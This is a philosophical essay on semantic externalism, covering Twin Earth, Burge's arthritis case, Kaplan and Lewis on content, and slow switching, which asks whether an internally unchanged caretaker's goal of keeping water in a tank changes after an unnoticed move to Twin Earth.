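# Semantic externalism and whether an unchanged mind's goals change when its world does

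## Twin Earth, arthritis and the case for externalism

Semantic externalism is the view that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside that person's body. These facts might be the chemistry of the local liquids, the way other speakers use a word, or the thinker's past contact with a thing. Internalism is the opposing view that what goes on inside a thinker fully determines what she thinks. Philosophers have debated the two views since the 1970s, mostly using beliefs as examples, but the question also arises for desires and goals. If a mind stays exactly the same while the world around it changes, does it still have the same goals?

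Philosophers call what a person believes or wants the *content* of the belief or desire. Content determines when a belief is true and what would fulfil a desire. Suppose a caretaker has the goal of keeping water in a tank. The content of the goal determines what the tank must hold for the goal to be met. One night, someone moves the caretaker and the tank, unnoticed, to a place where a different liquid comes out of the taps. Nothing inside the caretaker ever changes, and the caretaker goes on topping up the tank. Whether this is success or failure depends on what the goal is about now.

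*Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* (Gertler 2012) makes the dispute exact in the usual way, by asking whether properties such as thinking that water quenches thirst *supervene* on the thinker's intrinsic properties. They supervene if two thinkers can never differ in content without also differing in some intrinsic respect. Internalists say that they do, and externalists deny it. Externalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* defines it, need only hold for some mental content. Gertler cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers described themselves as externalists. She doubts that anyone has drawn the line between inside and outside in a way that sorts the familiar positions correctly, and she would drop the question. The line is at least easy to draw for the caretaker, because everything under the skin stays the same.

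### What the older picture assumed

The modern debate began with an argument about words in Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam starts by distinguishing two things that people call the meaning of a term. The *extension* of a term is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. (Putnam warns that this is a severe idealization, because plenty of plants are neither clearly trees nor clearly something else.) The *intension* is something like the concept that goes with the term. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, but they plainly differ in intension. *Reference* is a looser word for the relation between a term and what it picks out, such as a name and its bearer, or "water" and a kind of stuff.

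So terms with one extension can have two intensions. Philosophers took it as obvious that the reverse could not happen, and Putnam remarks that nobody had ever offered an argument for this. He traced the conviction to a pair of assumptions:

1. To know what a term means is simply to be in a particular psychological state.
2. The meaning of a term, in the sense of its intension, determines its extension.

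In everyday speech, a man who is jealous of his neighbor is in a psychological state that he could not be in if the neighbor did not exist. Putnam calls such states wide. A *narrow* psychological state requires the existence of nobody and nothing besides the person who is in it, and Putnam takes the tradition to have had narrow states in mind. On that reading, the two assumptions together imply that two speakers in the same narrow state must be talking about the same things, because the narrow state fixes the intension and the intension fixes the extension. This holds even if meanings are abstract objects and not mental, as the logician Gottlob Frege thought, because grasping an abstract object is still something that an individual mind does.

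### Twin Earth

Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet that is almost exactly like Earth and even has people who speak English. The liquid in its lakes and rivers tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. People there call it "water." Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same on both planets, but would change their minds after analyzing the liquid.

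Then he turns the clock back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have done the chemistry. Oscar is a typical speaker of English on Earth. His counterpart on Twin Earth has the same feelings and the same interior monologue, and holds about "water" every belief that Oscar holds about water. The date matters because it removes every difference in knowledge between the planets, including differences among experts. The argument then runs:

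1. In 1750 Oscar and his twin are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. In 1750 Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O and false of XYZ, while his twin's word is true of XYZ and false of H2O.
3. If narrow psychological state determined extension, their words would have the same extension.

So narrow psychological state does not determine extension, and at least one of the two traditional assumptions is false. Putnam gives up the assumption that meanings are mental and keeps the assumption that terms with different extensions have different meanings.

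A well-known objection is that the twins are not physical duplicates, because human bodies contain a lot of water and the body of Oscar's twin would contain XYZ instead. Using a substance that people do not ingest avoids the problem. Putnam had already described such a case, in which the pots and pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which its inhabitants call "aluminum," and only a metallurgist can tell the two metals apart. Writers on the subject still use the water example out of habit and switch to aluminum when someone objects.

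Most of the real disagreement is over whether "water" in 1750 covered any clear, drinkable liquid of the right sort, including XYZ. Putnam argues that it didn't, based on how people teach such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. She also presupposes that this stuff is the same liquid as most of what her community calls "water", so if the glass turns out to hold gin, she takes the lesson back. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a theoretical matter that may take any amount of research to settle, and later research may overturn the verdict. A speaker in 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would therefore have been wrong, because she would have believed falsely that it was the same liquid as the contents of Lake Michigan. On this account, "water" had the same extension in 1750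 as in 1850, even though speakers' beliefs about the liquid had changed.

Eddy Zemach and D. H. Mellor soon objected to Putnam's argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. Zemach doubted that pointing at a glass of water could have singled out H2O before chemistry existed, and accused Putnam of stipulating that it did. Mellor added that people choose specimens to fit what they already know, so the specimens can hardly determine how a word is used.

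Putnam's best evidence against this kind of objection is probably his discussion of gold. He considers a piece of metal that passes every test for gold known to Archimedes but fails a modern one, and he holds that the Greek word never applied to it. If Archimedes had watched the metal separate into two metals on melting, or vaporize at the wrong temperature, he would have concluded that it might not be gold, even though it had passed the old tests. This is a claim about what speakers intend by their words, and the premise about 1750 is only as well supported as that claim. Putnam treats the claim as empirical. He grants that nobody can be certain about ancient Greek, but he thinks there is no serious doubt about present-day English.

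Putnam's other famous case concerns elms and beeches. He says he cannot tell them apart and has the same concept of both, that of a common deciduous tree. But when he uses the word "elm" it still refers to elms, and "beech" to beeches. One could object that his psychological state must differ between the two words, if only because he believes they stand for different trees. To answer this, Putnam imagines a Twin Earth where the two words are swapped, and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself who lives there. The duplicate is in the same psychological state as Putnam but means beech when he says "elm."

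The division of linguistic labor, as Putnam calls it, makes this possible. Many people care whether a wedding ring is gold, but most rely on the few who can test it, both to check the ring and, in effect, to settle what the word is true of. The community as a whole has the means to fix the extension of "elm" or "gold", which an ordinary speaker does not acquire by learning the word. Some words, such as "chair", don't work this way, and neither did "water" in 1750, because there were no experts on its composition. Putnam's examples therefore involve two kinds of outside fact. The extension of "water" in 1750 depends on the stuff in the lakes, and the extension of "elm" depends on other speakers. The caretaker encounters both a new liquid and new neighbors on arriving at the new place.

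Putnam's slogan, "'meanings' just ain't in the head," has misled people into thinking that externalism is about where thoughts are located. Donald Davidson's comparison with sunburn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia repeats, is more helpful. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical burn from a lamp is not a sunburn. Yet a sunburn is still on the skin. Similarly, a thought can be in the head even though facts outside the head help determine which thought it is.

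### From words to thoughts

None of this yet shows anything about what Oscar believes or wants. Putnam even said that Oscar and his twin could have identical thoughts. The philosophers Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the argument to beliefs and desires. The simplest version of their argument relies on how people report attitudes. To say what somebody believes or hopes, we put a sentence after the word "that," and the sentence gives the content of the attitude. If "there is some water nearby" means one thing for Oscar and another for his twin, then the beliefs and hopes they express with it differ too.

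Burge thought that this needed more defense, and he gave it in *Other Bodies* (1982). His example happens to be a hope. Adam, on Earth, thinks to himself, "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope." His counterpart on Twin Earth thinks the same words. Burge coins "twater" as an English word for XYZ and says that Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles, while the counterpart hopes that there is some twater. (Burge sets his version after the discovery of the chemistry, among people whom the news has not reached, so that he can leave the disputed year 1750 out of it.)

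Burge takes seriously a deflationary reading of the case, on which Adam and his counterpart may share one belief content and merely apply it to different liquids. Suppose Alfred looks at a sound apple and believes it to be wholesome. If the apple were swapped for one that looked the same but was rotten inside, his belief would be false, but nobody would need to say that his mind was any different. He would be applying the same belief content to a different apple. Burge complains that McGinn's earlier argument shows no more than a difference of this kind.

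Burge answers that "water" does not work like "this apple." If we replace "water" in the report of Adam's hope with "the liquid which covers two-thirds of the face of the earth," the report may become false, even though both expressions pick out the same liquid, because Adam may never have thought of water in that way. The word "water" in the report conveys how Adam thinks of the stuff, as well as which stuff it is. Adam's attitudes and his counterpart's can differ even when neither has a sample in front of him. Suppose somebody tells Adam that water lacks oxygen, and he believes it. His belief is false, but his counterpart, who hears and believes the same words, has a true belief, since XYZ (we may suppose) lacks oxygen.

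Putnam had confused this point by suggesting that "water" is *indexical*, like "here" and "I", and means roughly the stuff that is the same liquid as the water around here. Burge objects that if this were right, English speakers who traveled to Twin Earth and called the local liquid "water" would be speaking the truth, because "around here" would then refer to Twin Earth. In fact they would be mistaken, as Putnam's own account of the visit implies. The disagreement matters for the caretaker because a goal whose content worked like "here" would be about XYZ on the first morning. On Burge's view, the newly arrived caretaker still wants water, and has none.

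Burge gives two reasons to deny that the counterpart has thoughts about water. First, the counterpart has never encountered water or met anyone who has, and his language has no word for it, so it would be a mystery how he acquired the concept. Second, if his thoughts were about water, a great many of his ordinary beliefs would be false while Adam's were true, even though the two men acquired their beliefs in parallel ways and act on them equally successfully.

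These reasons are weaker than the conclusion's popularity suggests. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, accepts the conclusion but rejects both reasons for it. The point about acquisition presupposes a theory of how people get concepts, and Burge does not supply one. As for success, a false belief can work just as well as a true one. If XYZ replaced all the water in Adam's neighborhood, his belief that there is water nearby would be false, but he would drink and wash exactly as before.

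Dierig's repair starts from Saul Kripke's principle that a normal speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. If the speaker uses another language, we report his belief by translating the sentence. The counterpart assents to "There is water within one kilometer," which is true in his language because his word "water" refers to XYZ. In English, the same sentence about the same place is false. Translation preserves truth, so the English sentence doesn't translate his. His assent therefore supports crediting him with a belief about twater, but not one about water.

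An internalist could claim that Oscar's twin holds both beliefs but can never express the one about water, provided that Oscar also has a belief about twater that he can never express. Dierig replies that if we attribute extra beliefs because two concepts come with the same images and tests, we must also say that a person who takes a tree for an elm takes it for a beech. That is absurd, since the person knows that elms and beeches are different trees. Dierig acknowledges that the whole argument assumes that XYZ is not water, that causal links fix the reference of "water," that sincere assent reveals belief, and that translation preserves truth. It depends most on the first two assumptions, which an internalist unpersuaded by Putnam's argument about gold will not grant.

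### The arthritis patient

Burge had already published a different argument in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). It has three steps, none of which involves another planet or hidden chemistry.

In the first, a man has many beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom of it. These beliefs are all true or at least ordinary. He also comes to believe that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor. The doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

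In the second step, Burge imagines that the man's body has had the same history from birth. He has the same diseases and sensations, hears and says the same words at the same times, and is disposed to respond in the same ways, up to the moment when he reports his fear. But in this imagined community, doctors, lexicographers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh.

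The third step is to interpret the second life as one in which the man has no thoughts about arthritis. Nobody around him has a word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see where he could have got the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh," he expresses a true belief about a broader condition, which later writers call "tharthritis." In the first life, the same words expressed a false belief about arthritis. Nothing inside the man differs between the two lives, so the difference in content comes from his community. Burge adds that the man could have dropped dead on voicing his fear. The doctor's correction shows what he had been thinking, but the content of his belief does not depend on it.

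Burge's argument applies much more widely than Twin Earth does. Putnam's argument depends on a substance, such as water, whose hidden nature a whole society can be ignorant of. Burge's depends only on someone partly misunderstanding a word while using it well enough to count as competent, and people do that with nearly every sort of word. Burge says he could have used a word for an artifact, a color, a social role, a historical style or a bodily movement, and the argument covers contracts and sofas as well as metals. If it works, other people's usage helps determine the content of much of what a person wants.

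Philosophers dispute whether Burge's argument works. Tim Crane and Kent Bach, among others, hold that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in a thigh does not have the concept of arthritis. On their view, he has the concept of tharthritis in both lives and mislabels it in one. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of "Arthritis"*, denies that Burge's cases extend Putnam's result to all general terms. Dierig sets the argument aside on the ground that most participants in the debate think it rests on dubious intuitions. The central disagreement is over how to interpret the man's readiness to accept correction. Burge's defenders take it as a sign that he was talking about arthritis all along and had a fact wrong. Crane points out that the man has the same dispositions in both lives, and infers that he has the same concept. But the same disposition to defer to his doctor can lead him to different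 conclusions in the two lives, because the doctors would tell him different things. A critic who holds that the concept is the same in both lives also has to explain why the man so quickly gives up a belief that, on the critic's account, was true.

### Names

Proper names gave externalists their simplest model of how an outside fact could attach a word to a thing. In *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures, Kripke attacked the idea that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description. Many people can say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist or something, which fits thousands of people, but they still refer to Feynman. Many know of Kurt Gödel only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If a man named Schmidt had in fact done the work and Gödel had got hold of the manuscript, people who say "Gödel" would still not have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke proposed that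 a chain of speakers connects a name with its bearer. Parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. A later speaker refers to that same person even if she has forgotten where she heard the name. As Sider explains in *Kripke's Theory of Reference*, an initial "baptism" attaches the name by pointing or by description, and each new user then intends to keep the reference of the person she got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so she starts a new chain.

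### Two lives and one life

All of these arguments compare lives spent in different surroundings. Oscar's twin has never encountered H2O. In the second version of Burge's case, the patient has spent his whole life among people who use "arthritis" broadly; Burge does not take the man from the first version and change the usage around him. If the arguments are sound, they show that inner state alone does not settle content, but not that the content of one person's thoughts changes when his surroundings do.

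A little notation makes the gap visible. Write $C(I, E)$ for the content that a thinker has, given inner state $I$ and outer circumstances $E$, where $E$ includes the past as well as the present. Twin Earth shows, if it shows anything, that

$$C(I, \text{Earth}) \neq C(I, \text{Twin Earth}).$$

The caretaker who has moved is in neither situation. The content of that caretaker's goal is $C(I, \text{Earth, then Twin Earth})$, and the inequality is compatible with any value for it. If content depends only on the circumstances in which the caretaker acquired the concept, the goal remains about water for good. If it depends only on present surroundings, the goal becomes about XYZ on arrival. If it depends on both, the goal might change late, or its content might be indeterminate for a period, with no fact making it about one liquid rather than the other.

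Where the founding texts discuss time, they mostly suggest that content stays the same. Putnam says that "gold" has kept its extension for two thousand years, despite enormous changes in what people believed about gold. On Kripke's account, a name can keep its reference across generations of speakers who know less and less about its bearer. Burge's travelers still mean water by "water" when they arrive on Twin Earth. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia, Burge holds that a thinker's commitments to things around her fix her contents gradually, so a sudden switch would not normally change them at once. That leaves open what a long stay would do, a question philosophers have since explored through "slow switching" cases, in which travelers remain on Twin Earth for years.

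## What a goal's content is, and what can change when the world changes

Whether years on Twin Earth would change the caretaker's goal depends on what counts as changing it. If the tank springs a leak, the goal is no longer met, but it is still the same goal.

### When a desire is satisfied

Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends the usual view that a desire relates a person to a proposition and is satisfied if and only if the proposition is true. For example, Jamie's desire to have a Persian rug is satisfied if and only if Jamie has a Persian rug. Jackson, in *Narrow Content and Representation*, explains the idea underlying this view: to represent something is to divide the possibilities into those that fit and those that don't. A belief divides them according to how we take things to be, and a desire according to how we would like them to be. So the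 content of the caretaker's goal is the set of possible situations in which the tank holds some water, and the goal is satisfied if the actual situation is one of them.

Whether a desire is satisfied in this sense doesn't depend on whether the person feels satisfied. Farokhi Kakesh imagines someone who wants chocolate cake and, while blindfolded, eats something else that tastes and smells exactly like it. The eater is happy, but the desire for cake is unsatisfied. Conversely, a fan's desire that her team win the World Cup is satisfied when the team wins, even if she never hears the result. If the caretaker's goal is still about water, then a caretaker admiring a tank full of XYZ is like the blindfolded eater, pleased even though the goal is unsatisfied.

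Farokhi Kakesh mentions another account of satisfaction, by Shaw, on which a desire to eat is satisfied when eating ends it in the normal way, through the mechanisms that make us feel full. This account would not solve the Twin Earth puzzle. Drinking XYZ would end a traveler's thirst, but we would still have to decide whether that was the normal way for a desire for water to end.

### Wanting water on Twin Earth

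The Twin Earth argument carries over from belief to desire with satisfaction in place of truth:

1. Oscar and his twin are alike inside, and each says "I want a glass of water."
2. A glass of H2O would satisfy Oscar's desire, and a glass of XYZ would not. For his twin it is the other way around.
3. Desires with different satisfaction conditions have different contents.

So a person's internal state does not determine what she wants. The claim about the twin needs the most support. Burge's two reasons for denying that the twin has beliefs about water also apply to desire. Someone without the concept of water can't want water, and if the twin did want it, no drink he ever took would have satisfied that desire. Dierig's doubts apply too, because a desire that is never satisfied can still lead a person to drinks that keep him alive.

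A better reason, I would suggest to anyone who already accepts the argument for belief, is that beliefs and desires have to fit together.

If the twin believed that twater (Burge's word for XYZ) came out of the tap but wanted water, his belief and desire together would give him no reason to go to the tap. Since he goes there whenever he is thirsty, we should take his belief and desire to be about the same substance.

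Because of the same fit between belief and desire, we cannot tell from behavior which liquid the caretaker wants. A caretaker who wants water and mistakes the local liquid for it will top up the tank, and so will one who wants twater and correctly believes the local liquid is twater.

The argument does not cover every goal. In *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, Chalmers calls an expression "Twin-Earthable" if a speaker can use it without deferring to anyone and still have a twin whose corresponding use has a different extension. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" is not. So a planet's hidden chemistry can affect a goal of having water in the tank, but it cannot affect the "zero" in a goal of having zero leaks. If the goal-holder defers to other people about the word, Burge's arthritis argument may apply.

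### What desire reports leave out

So far the words after "wants" have served as a guide to content. In *Specifying Desires* (2013), Fara argues that these words often don't state exactly what would satisfy the desire. For example, Fiona truly says that she wants to catch a fish, but she wants one big enough for a meal. If she caught only a tiny minnow, she would have caught a fish without satisfying her desire.

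This makes trouble for three principles that look harmless separately:

1. If "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is true, she stands in the wanting relation to the proposition that she catches a fish.
2. If she stands in that relation to a proposition, she has a desire with that proposition as its content.
3. A desire with that content is satisfied in exactly the situations where the proposition is true.

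Together they imply that Fiona has a desire that a minnow would satisfy. Fara therefore rejects the combination. David Braun defends it with two replies, which Farokhi Kakesh describes. His first suggestion is that Fiona's words are strictly false, but she uses them to convey something true. Similarly, a teacher who tells her seminar "I want everyone to arrive on time" does not want every human being to do so, and her students understand what she means. His second suggestion is that Fiona has two desires, one for a fish and one for a meal-sized fish. The minnow satisfies the first desire but leaves Fiona unsatisfied.

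Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting what you want*, side with Fara. Their example is Millie, who wants milk with her cookie when the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. If someone objects that Millie doesn't want milk, only fresh milk, she can reply that she wants both. The teacher, however, has to back down when someone objects that she doesn't really want *everyone* to be on time. So Millie's words, unlike the teacher's, seem to be true.

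Grant and Phillips-Brown argue against the suggestion that there are two desires. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, so if Millie had a desire that any milk would satisfy, she should be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, and she isn't. One could reply that she is disposed to drink it but disgust stops her. To answer this, they describe Trina, who wants a tree planted to hide her neighbor's plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David* and can get only a bonsai. Trina has nothing against the bonsai but doesn't care whether anyone plants it, so no contrary desire is holding her back. This is a good argument, though Braun could answer that a general desire for a tree is only a means to the specific one, and stops motivating her when it can't serve that end. Farokhi Kakesh rejects both of Braun's replies but keeps the standard view of satisfaction, and traces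 the problem to an ambiguity in the desire report.

Whether XYZ can meet the caretaker's goal depends on whether the goal is narrower or wider than the report of it. Fiona's desire is narrower than its report, since only some fish will do. If the caretaker's goal is likewise narrower than "keep some water in the tank", because the water has to be clean, XYZ still fails to meet it. XYZ would meet the goal only if the goal were wider than the report, for instance if any clear liquid that kept fish alive would do. The report would then be false but close enough for most purposes, as when Grant and Phillips-Brown's Brigitte, who lives just outside the city limits, tells people at a party that she lives in Paris. On learning the chemistry, this caretaker could say "All right, it never had to be water." The puzzle concerns a caretaker who could not say that, because she really did want water.

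### Four kinds of change

A change in the world can make a difference to a goal in at least four ways:

1. *The goal stops being satisfied.* The tank leaks overnight. The caretaker wants exactly what she wanted before and no longer has it.
2. *The same content picks out something else.* A reporter wants to interview the president, whoever that may be. After the election, she has to interview a different person to get what she wants.
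3. *An indexical gets a new referent.* A woman locked in the trunk of a moving car wants the police to come here. The place they would have to reach changes with every mile, although she has no idea where she is.
4. *The content itself changes.* A farmer who grew up using "corn" for wheat moves to a country where it means maize, and gradually adopts the local usage. She still says "I want to grow corn," but she now says it to express a desire to grow maize.

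The farmer learned something, so her case involves an inner change. The disputed question is whether content can change in this way without one.

Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, distinguishes two kinds of meaning that let us tell these cases apart. The *character* of an expression is the rule that a competent speaker knows, such as the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Its *content* is what someone says by using it on a particular occasion. If one person says "I was insulted yesterday" today and another says it tomorrow, the sentence has the same character both times but expresses different contents.

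Kaplan also separates the *context* in which someone uses an expression from the *circumstance* in which we evaluate what she said. When he says "I do not exist," the context supplies the person he is talking about, namely Kaplan. What he said would be true in a circumstance where Kaplan had never been born, even if that circumstance contained no speakers at all. Character and content can then be treated as functions:

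$$\text{character: contexts} \to \text{contents}, \qquad \text{content: circumstances} \to \text{extensions}.$$

The extension of a sentence is its truth value, and the extension of "the president" is a person. An expression with character $K$, used in context $c$ and evaluated in circumstance $w$, has the extension $K(c)(w)$.

The leak and the election change only $w$. The content $K(c)$ is the same function as before, but its value is now "false" for the sentence about the tank and a new person for "the president." The moving car changes $c$, and this changes the content $K(c)$, though $K$ stays the same. The farmer's new usage changes $K$.

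Theorists have some choice about where to draw the line between circumstance and content. Kaplan observes that one can treat the time as part of the circumstance, so that a single content is true in March and false in May, or build the date into the content, so that its truth value never changes over time. On the second option, the reporter who wants to interview the current president has a desire with one content in March and a desire with another in May. The choice between these options doesn't affect whom she has to interview in either month.

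Burge argued that "water" is not an indexical, and on Kaplan's account a non-indexical expression has the same content in every context. If both are right, moving the caretaker cannot change the content of her goal merely by changing $c$, as it would if the goal were about "the liquid around here." The move would have to change $K$ itself. Kaplan holds that linguistic conventions set a word's character. Whether the move changes $K$ therefore depends on whose conventions apply to somebody who has moved without knowing it.

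### Goals about oneself

Indexicals such as "today" can give an unchanged mind a new content. Suppose a woman thinks on Tuesday "I want to mail this letter today," sleeps dreamlessly, and wakes on Wednesday with the same thought. She wanted to mail it on Tuesday, and now she wants to mail it on Wednesday. To keep the old content she would have had to change the thought, since, as Frege noted, we must use "yesterday" to express what we expressed the day before with "today." Kaplan admits that he has no full account of what it takes to retain such a belief. If it requires adjusting the words correctly, then someone who has lost track of the date, like Rip van Winkle, can't retain such beliefs, which Kaplan finds strange.

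Kaplan also describes a version of Twin Earth that doesn't depend on chemistry. Castor and Pollux are identical twins whose experiences and brain states experimenters keep exactly alike. Each says "My brother was born before I was," and only Castor is right. They are in the same psychological state, but in his sense of belief they believe different things.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, accounts for such cases while treating the contents as the same. He takes the objects of belief and desire to be properties instead of propositions. On his view, believing something is ascribing a property to oneself, and wanting something is wanting to have a property. Castor and Pollux both ascribe to themselves the property of having an older brother, but only one of them has it.

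Lewis argues that desires need this treatment as well as beliefs. He imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit and want to inhabit precisely that one. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, and neither knows or much cares which of the two he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would gain a desire to have a property that one god has and the other lacks. This could not be a desire for another proposition to be true, because he already wants every proposition that is true at that world to be true.

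Time works the same way. Lewis, stuck reading graduate applications, wants the job to be over. Next Wednesday, sitting by the fire, he will want the same thing and have it. On both occasions he wants to have the property of being located after the end of admissions. On this account, the woman in the trunk also wants the same thing for the whole drive, namely to be where the police are coming. Kaplan would say that the content of her desire changes as the car moves. Kaplan and Lewis agree about where the police would have to go at any moment, so they differ mostly in what they call the object of the desire.

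Lewis made this choice because he thought the main purpose of assigning objects to attitudes is to describe states of the head by their causes and effects. Objects that varied while the head stayed the same would not serve that purpose. In the case of Putnam's elms, he held that if the meaning of Putnam's sentence depends on more than what is in Putnam's head, the sentence is an imperfect guide to what Putnam believes. On this approach an unchanged mind never acquires a new object of desire, but that alone does not settle which liquid would satisfy the caretaker. Suppose we describe her desire in Lewis's style, as a desire to have a tank containing the stuff she has dealt with under the name "water." After ten years on Twin Earth she has dealt with two liquids under that name, and the description does not determine which one counts.

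Lewis's theory also has a difficulty that affects its account of desire but not its account of belief. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that many of our desires concern outcomes in which we do not exist. The caretaker might want the tank to hold water long after her death. This is hard to understand as wanting a property for herself, since she will not be alive to have it.

### The caretaker

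The caretaker case does not come from the literature, though it borrows Putnam's planets. The caretaker acquired the goal "keep some water in the tank" on Earth in the ordinary way. The tank goes to Twin Earth with her, so "the tank" refers to the same object throughout. Her goal contains no "here" or "now" whose referent the move could change. She does not drink from the taps, so no XYZ gets into her body.

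The caretaker's goal that there be water in the tank is also not conditional on her continuing to have it. Some desires are conditional in this way. Farokhi Kakesh discusses Derek, who wants to swim when the Moon rises, but only if he still wants to by then. If he has lost interest when it does, it seems odd to say that his earlier desire was frustrated.

One could also leave the caretaker where she is and replace all the water around her with XYZ. A caretaker who moves leaves behind a planet full of water and a community that still uses "water" for it, and she joins a community with a different past. If the liquid changes around her instead, she keeps the same neighbors, who are as unaware of the switch as she is, and "here" still refers to the same place. If the content of her goal depends on other speakers, it could therefore differ between the two cases, even though she is filling her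 tank with XYZ in both.

Her staying the same inside can also be understood more or less strictly. In the strict version, nothing in her changes at all, as if she woke every morning in exactly the same state as the morning before. An ordinary traveler gains memories. After a month on Twin Earth, she remembers a month of topping up the tank, and these memories come from dealings with XYZ. If the content of her goal then changes, an internalist can attribute the change to the new memories.

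We can remove this difficulty by comparing her with a duplicate caretaker who stays on Earth and whose experiences match hers moment by moment. Their memories are internally the same, though hers come from contact with XYZ and her duplicate's come from contact with water. If they wanted the same thing at the start and want different things at the end, the difference can't be due to anything inside them.

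### The test

The question to ask of any account of content is whether it lets content change with no inner change. In the strict version, with $C$ and $I$ as before and $E_t$ for the caretaker's outer circumstances up to time $t$, the account allows such a change if it permits

$$C(I, E_t) \neq C(I, E_0).$$

If the caretaker forms memories, we compare her with her duplicate on Earth. Indexical cases easily meet this condition on Kaplan's way of counting, which is why the caretaker's goal contains no indexicals. A leak does not meet it, because it changes whether the goal is satisfied without changing what would satisfy it.

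Even if the caretaker's history fixes the content of her goal, that content can change, because her history gets longer. If a woman lives in one town for twenty years and then moves to another, the town where she has lived longest is the first for the next twenty years and the second after that. Her earlier life hasn't changed, and the switch needn't be due to anything in her body or mind. The town where she was born, however, stays the same however long she lives elsewhere. Content that depends on how the caretaker first acquired the concept of water is fixed in the same way, but content that depends on all her dealings with liquids can come to be about XYZ while she goes on filling the tank as before.

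## Moving a thinker and waiting: the slow-switching cases

In his 1988 paper *Individualism and Self-Knowledge*, Tyler Burge asks whether people can know their own thoughts if the content of those thoughts depends on their surroundings. To make the problem hard, he imagines someone who unknowingly moves between Earth and Twin Earth and stays in each place long enough for his thoughts to change. This person would have "no signs of the differences in his thoughts" (quoted in the lecture notes *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’*, 2004).

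The name "slow switching" goes back to the same paper, where Burge asks readers to imagine "a case of slow switching between actual home and actual twin-home situations" (quoted in Mulnix, *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*). Paul Boghossian published an objection to Burge a year later, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) credits the thought experiment to both.

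Most later writers use a version with a single trip, which is closer to the caretaker's. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, supposes that he wakes up on Twin Earth without knowing that he has moved. The first time he points at some XYZ and says "That's water," he is wrong, because his thoughts are still about H2O. After several years of contact with XYZ, and with people who call it "water," he has the concept of twater, so he is right when he says "That's water."

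### Why the change takes time

On the first day, the traveler's thoughts still have their old content, as Burge had already concluded about travelers in *Other Bodies*. This conclusion is hard to avoid, because if content changed on arrival, nobody could ever mistake a new liquid for an old one by applying the old word to it.

Why content should change later is less obvious. Stubbs (2021), in *Content Externalism and The Problem of Self-Knowledge*, explains why two kinds of externalist expect it to. For Burge's followers, a traveler who stays long enough leaves one speech community and joins another, in which "water" means something else. Kripke's followers would say that at some point her word stops naming water and starts naming twater. Stubbs notices that Kripke's theory might imply the opposite. If her word gets its reference through a chain of speakers leading back to the people who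 first named water, it will refer to water no matter how long she stays away. He calls this implausible and concludes that a Kripkean cannot be committed to such an account. But he assumes that content changes in order to reject a theory on which it doesn't, so his argument gives undecided readers no reason to think that it changes.

A better reason comes from Oscar's habits after he moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he gets used to saying "water" in the presence of XYZ and talking with the locals about it. After thirty years, almost everything he says with the word concerns XYZ, so if he still meant water, almost all of it would be false. Burge made the same objection to crediting Oscar's twin with thoughts about water. The weakness Dierig found in Burge's objection applies here too, since the false beliefs would serve Oscar just as well as true ones.

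Nobody has said how long the wait must be. Gibbons speaks of several years. Stubbs's Slow-Switching Sally might spend seven months on one planet and thirteen on the other, and he expects her thoughts to change "not long after" each move. This vagueness matters mainly because we don't know what happens during the wait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, almost no externalist has examined this at length.

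Jane Heal is an exception. She observes that if you asked the traveler in the first two or three days what he meant by "water," he would offer a mix of samples: what he bathed in last week, what is in this glass, what he skated on last winter, what comes out of that tap. Some of these are H2O and some are XYZ, so she asks when the switch is complete. Her account starts from Putnam's idea that a liquid counts as water if it is the same liquid as certain samples. Those samples can set the standard only because people remember particular specimens and can generally recognize them again. Heal concludes that a slow switch happens when specimens from the new place, which the traveler remembers and can identify, become the standard instead.

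Heal also shows that a traveler's own words can support either reading. Late in his stay, he says that water is the only thing he drinks now, though many years ago he drank water fortified by gin. One can argue that the first "water" is about the XYZ in front of him and that the word means the same both times, so he is talking about twater throughout. One can argue equally well from the second "water," which helps to express a memory of Earth, that he is talking about H2O throughout. We face the same choice with a caretaker who thinks "I'll put water in the tank today, as I did before the summer."

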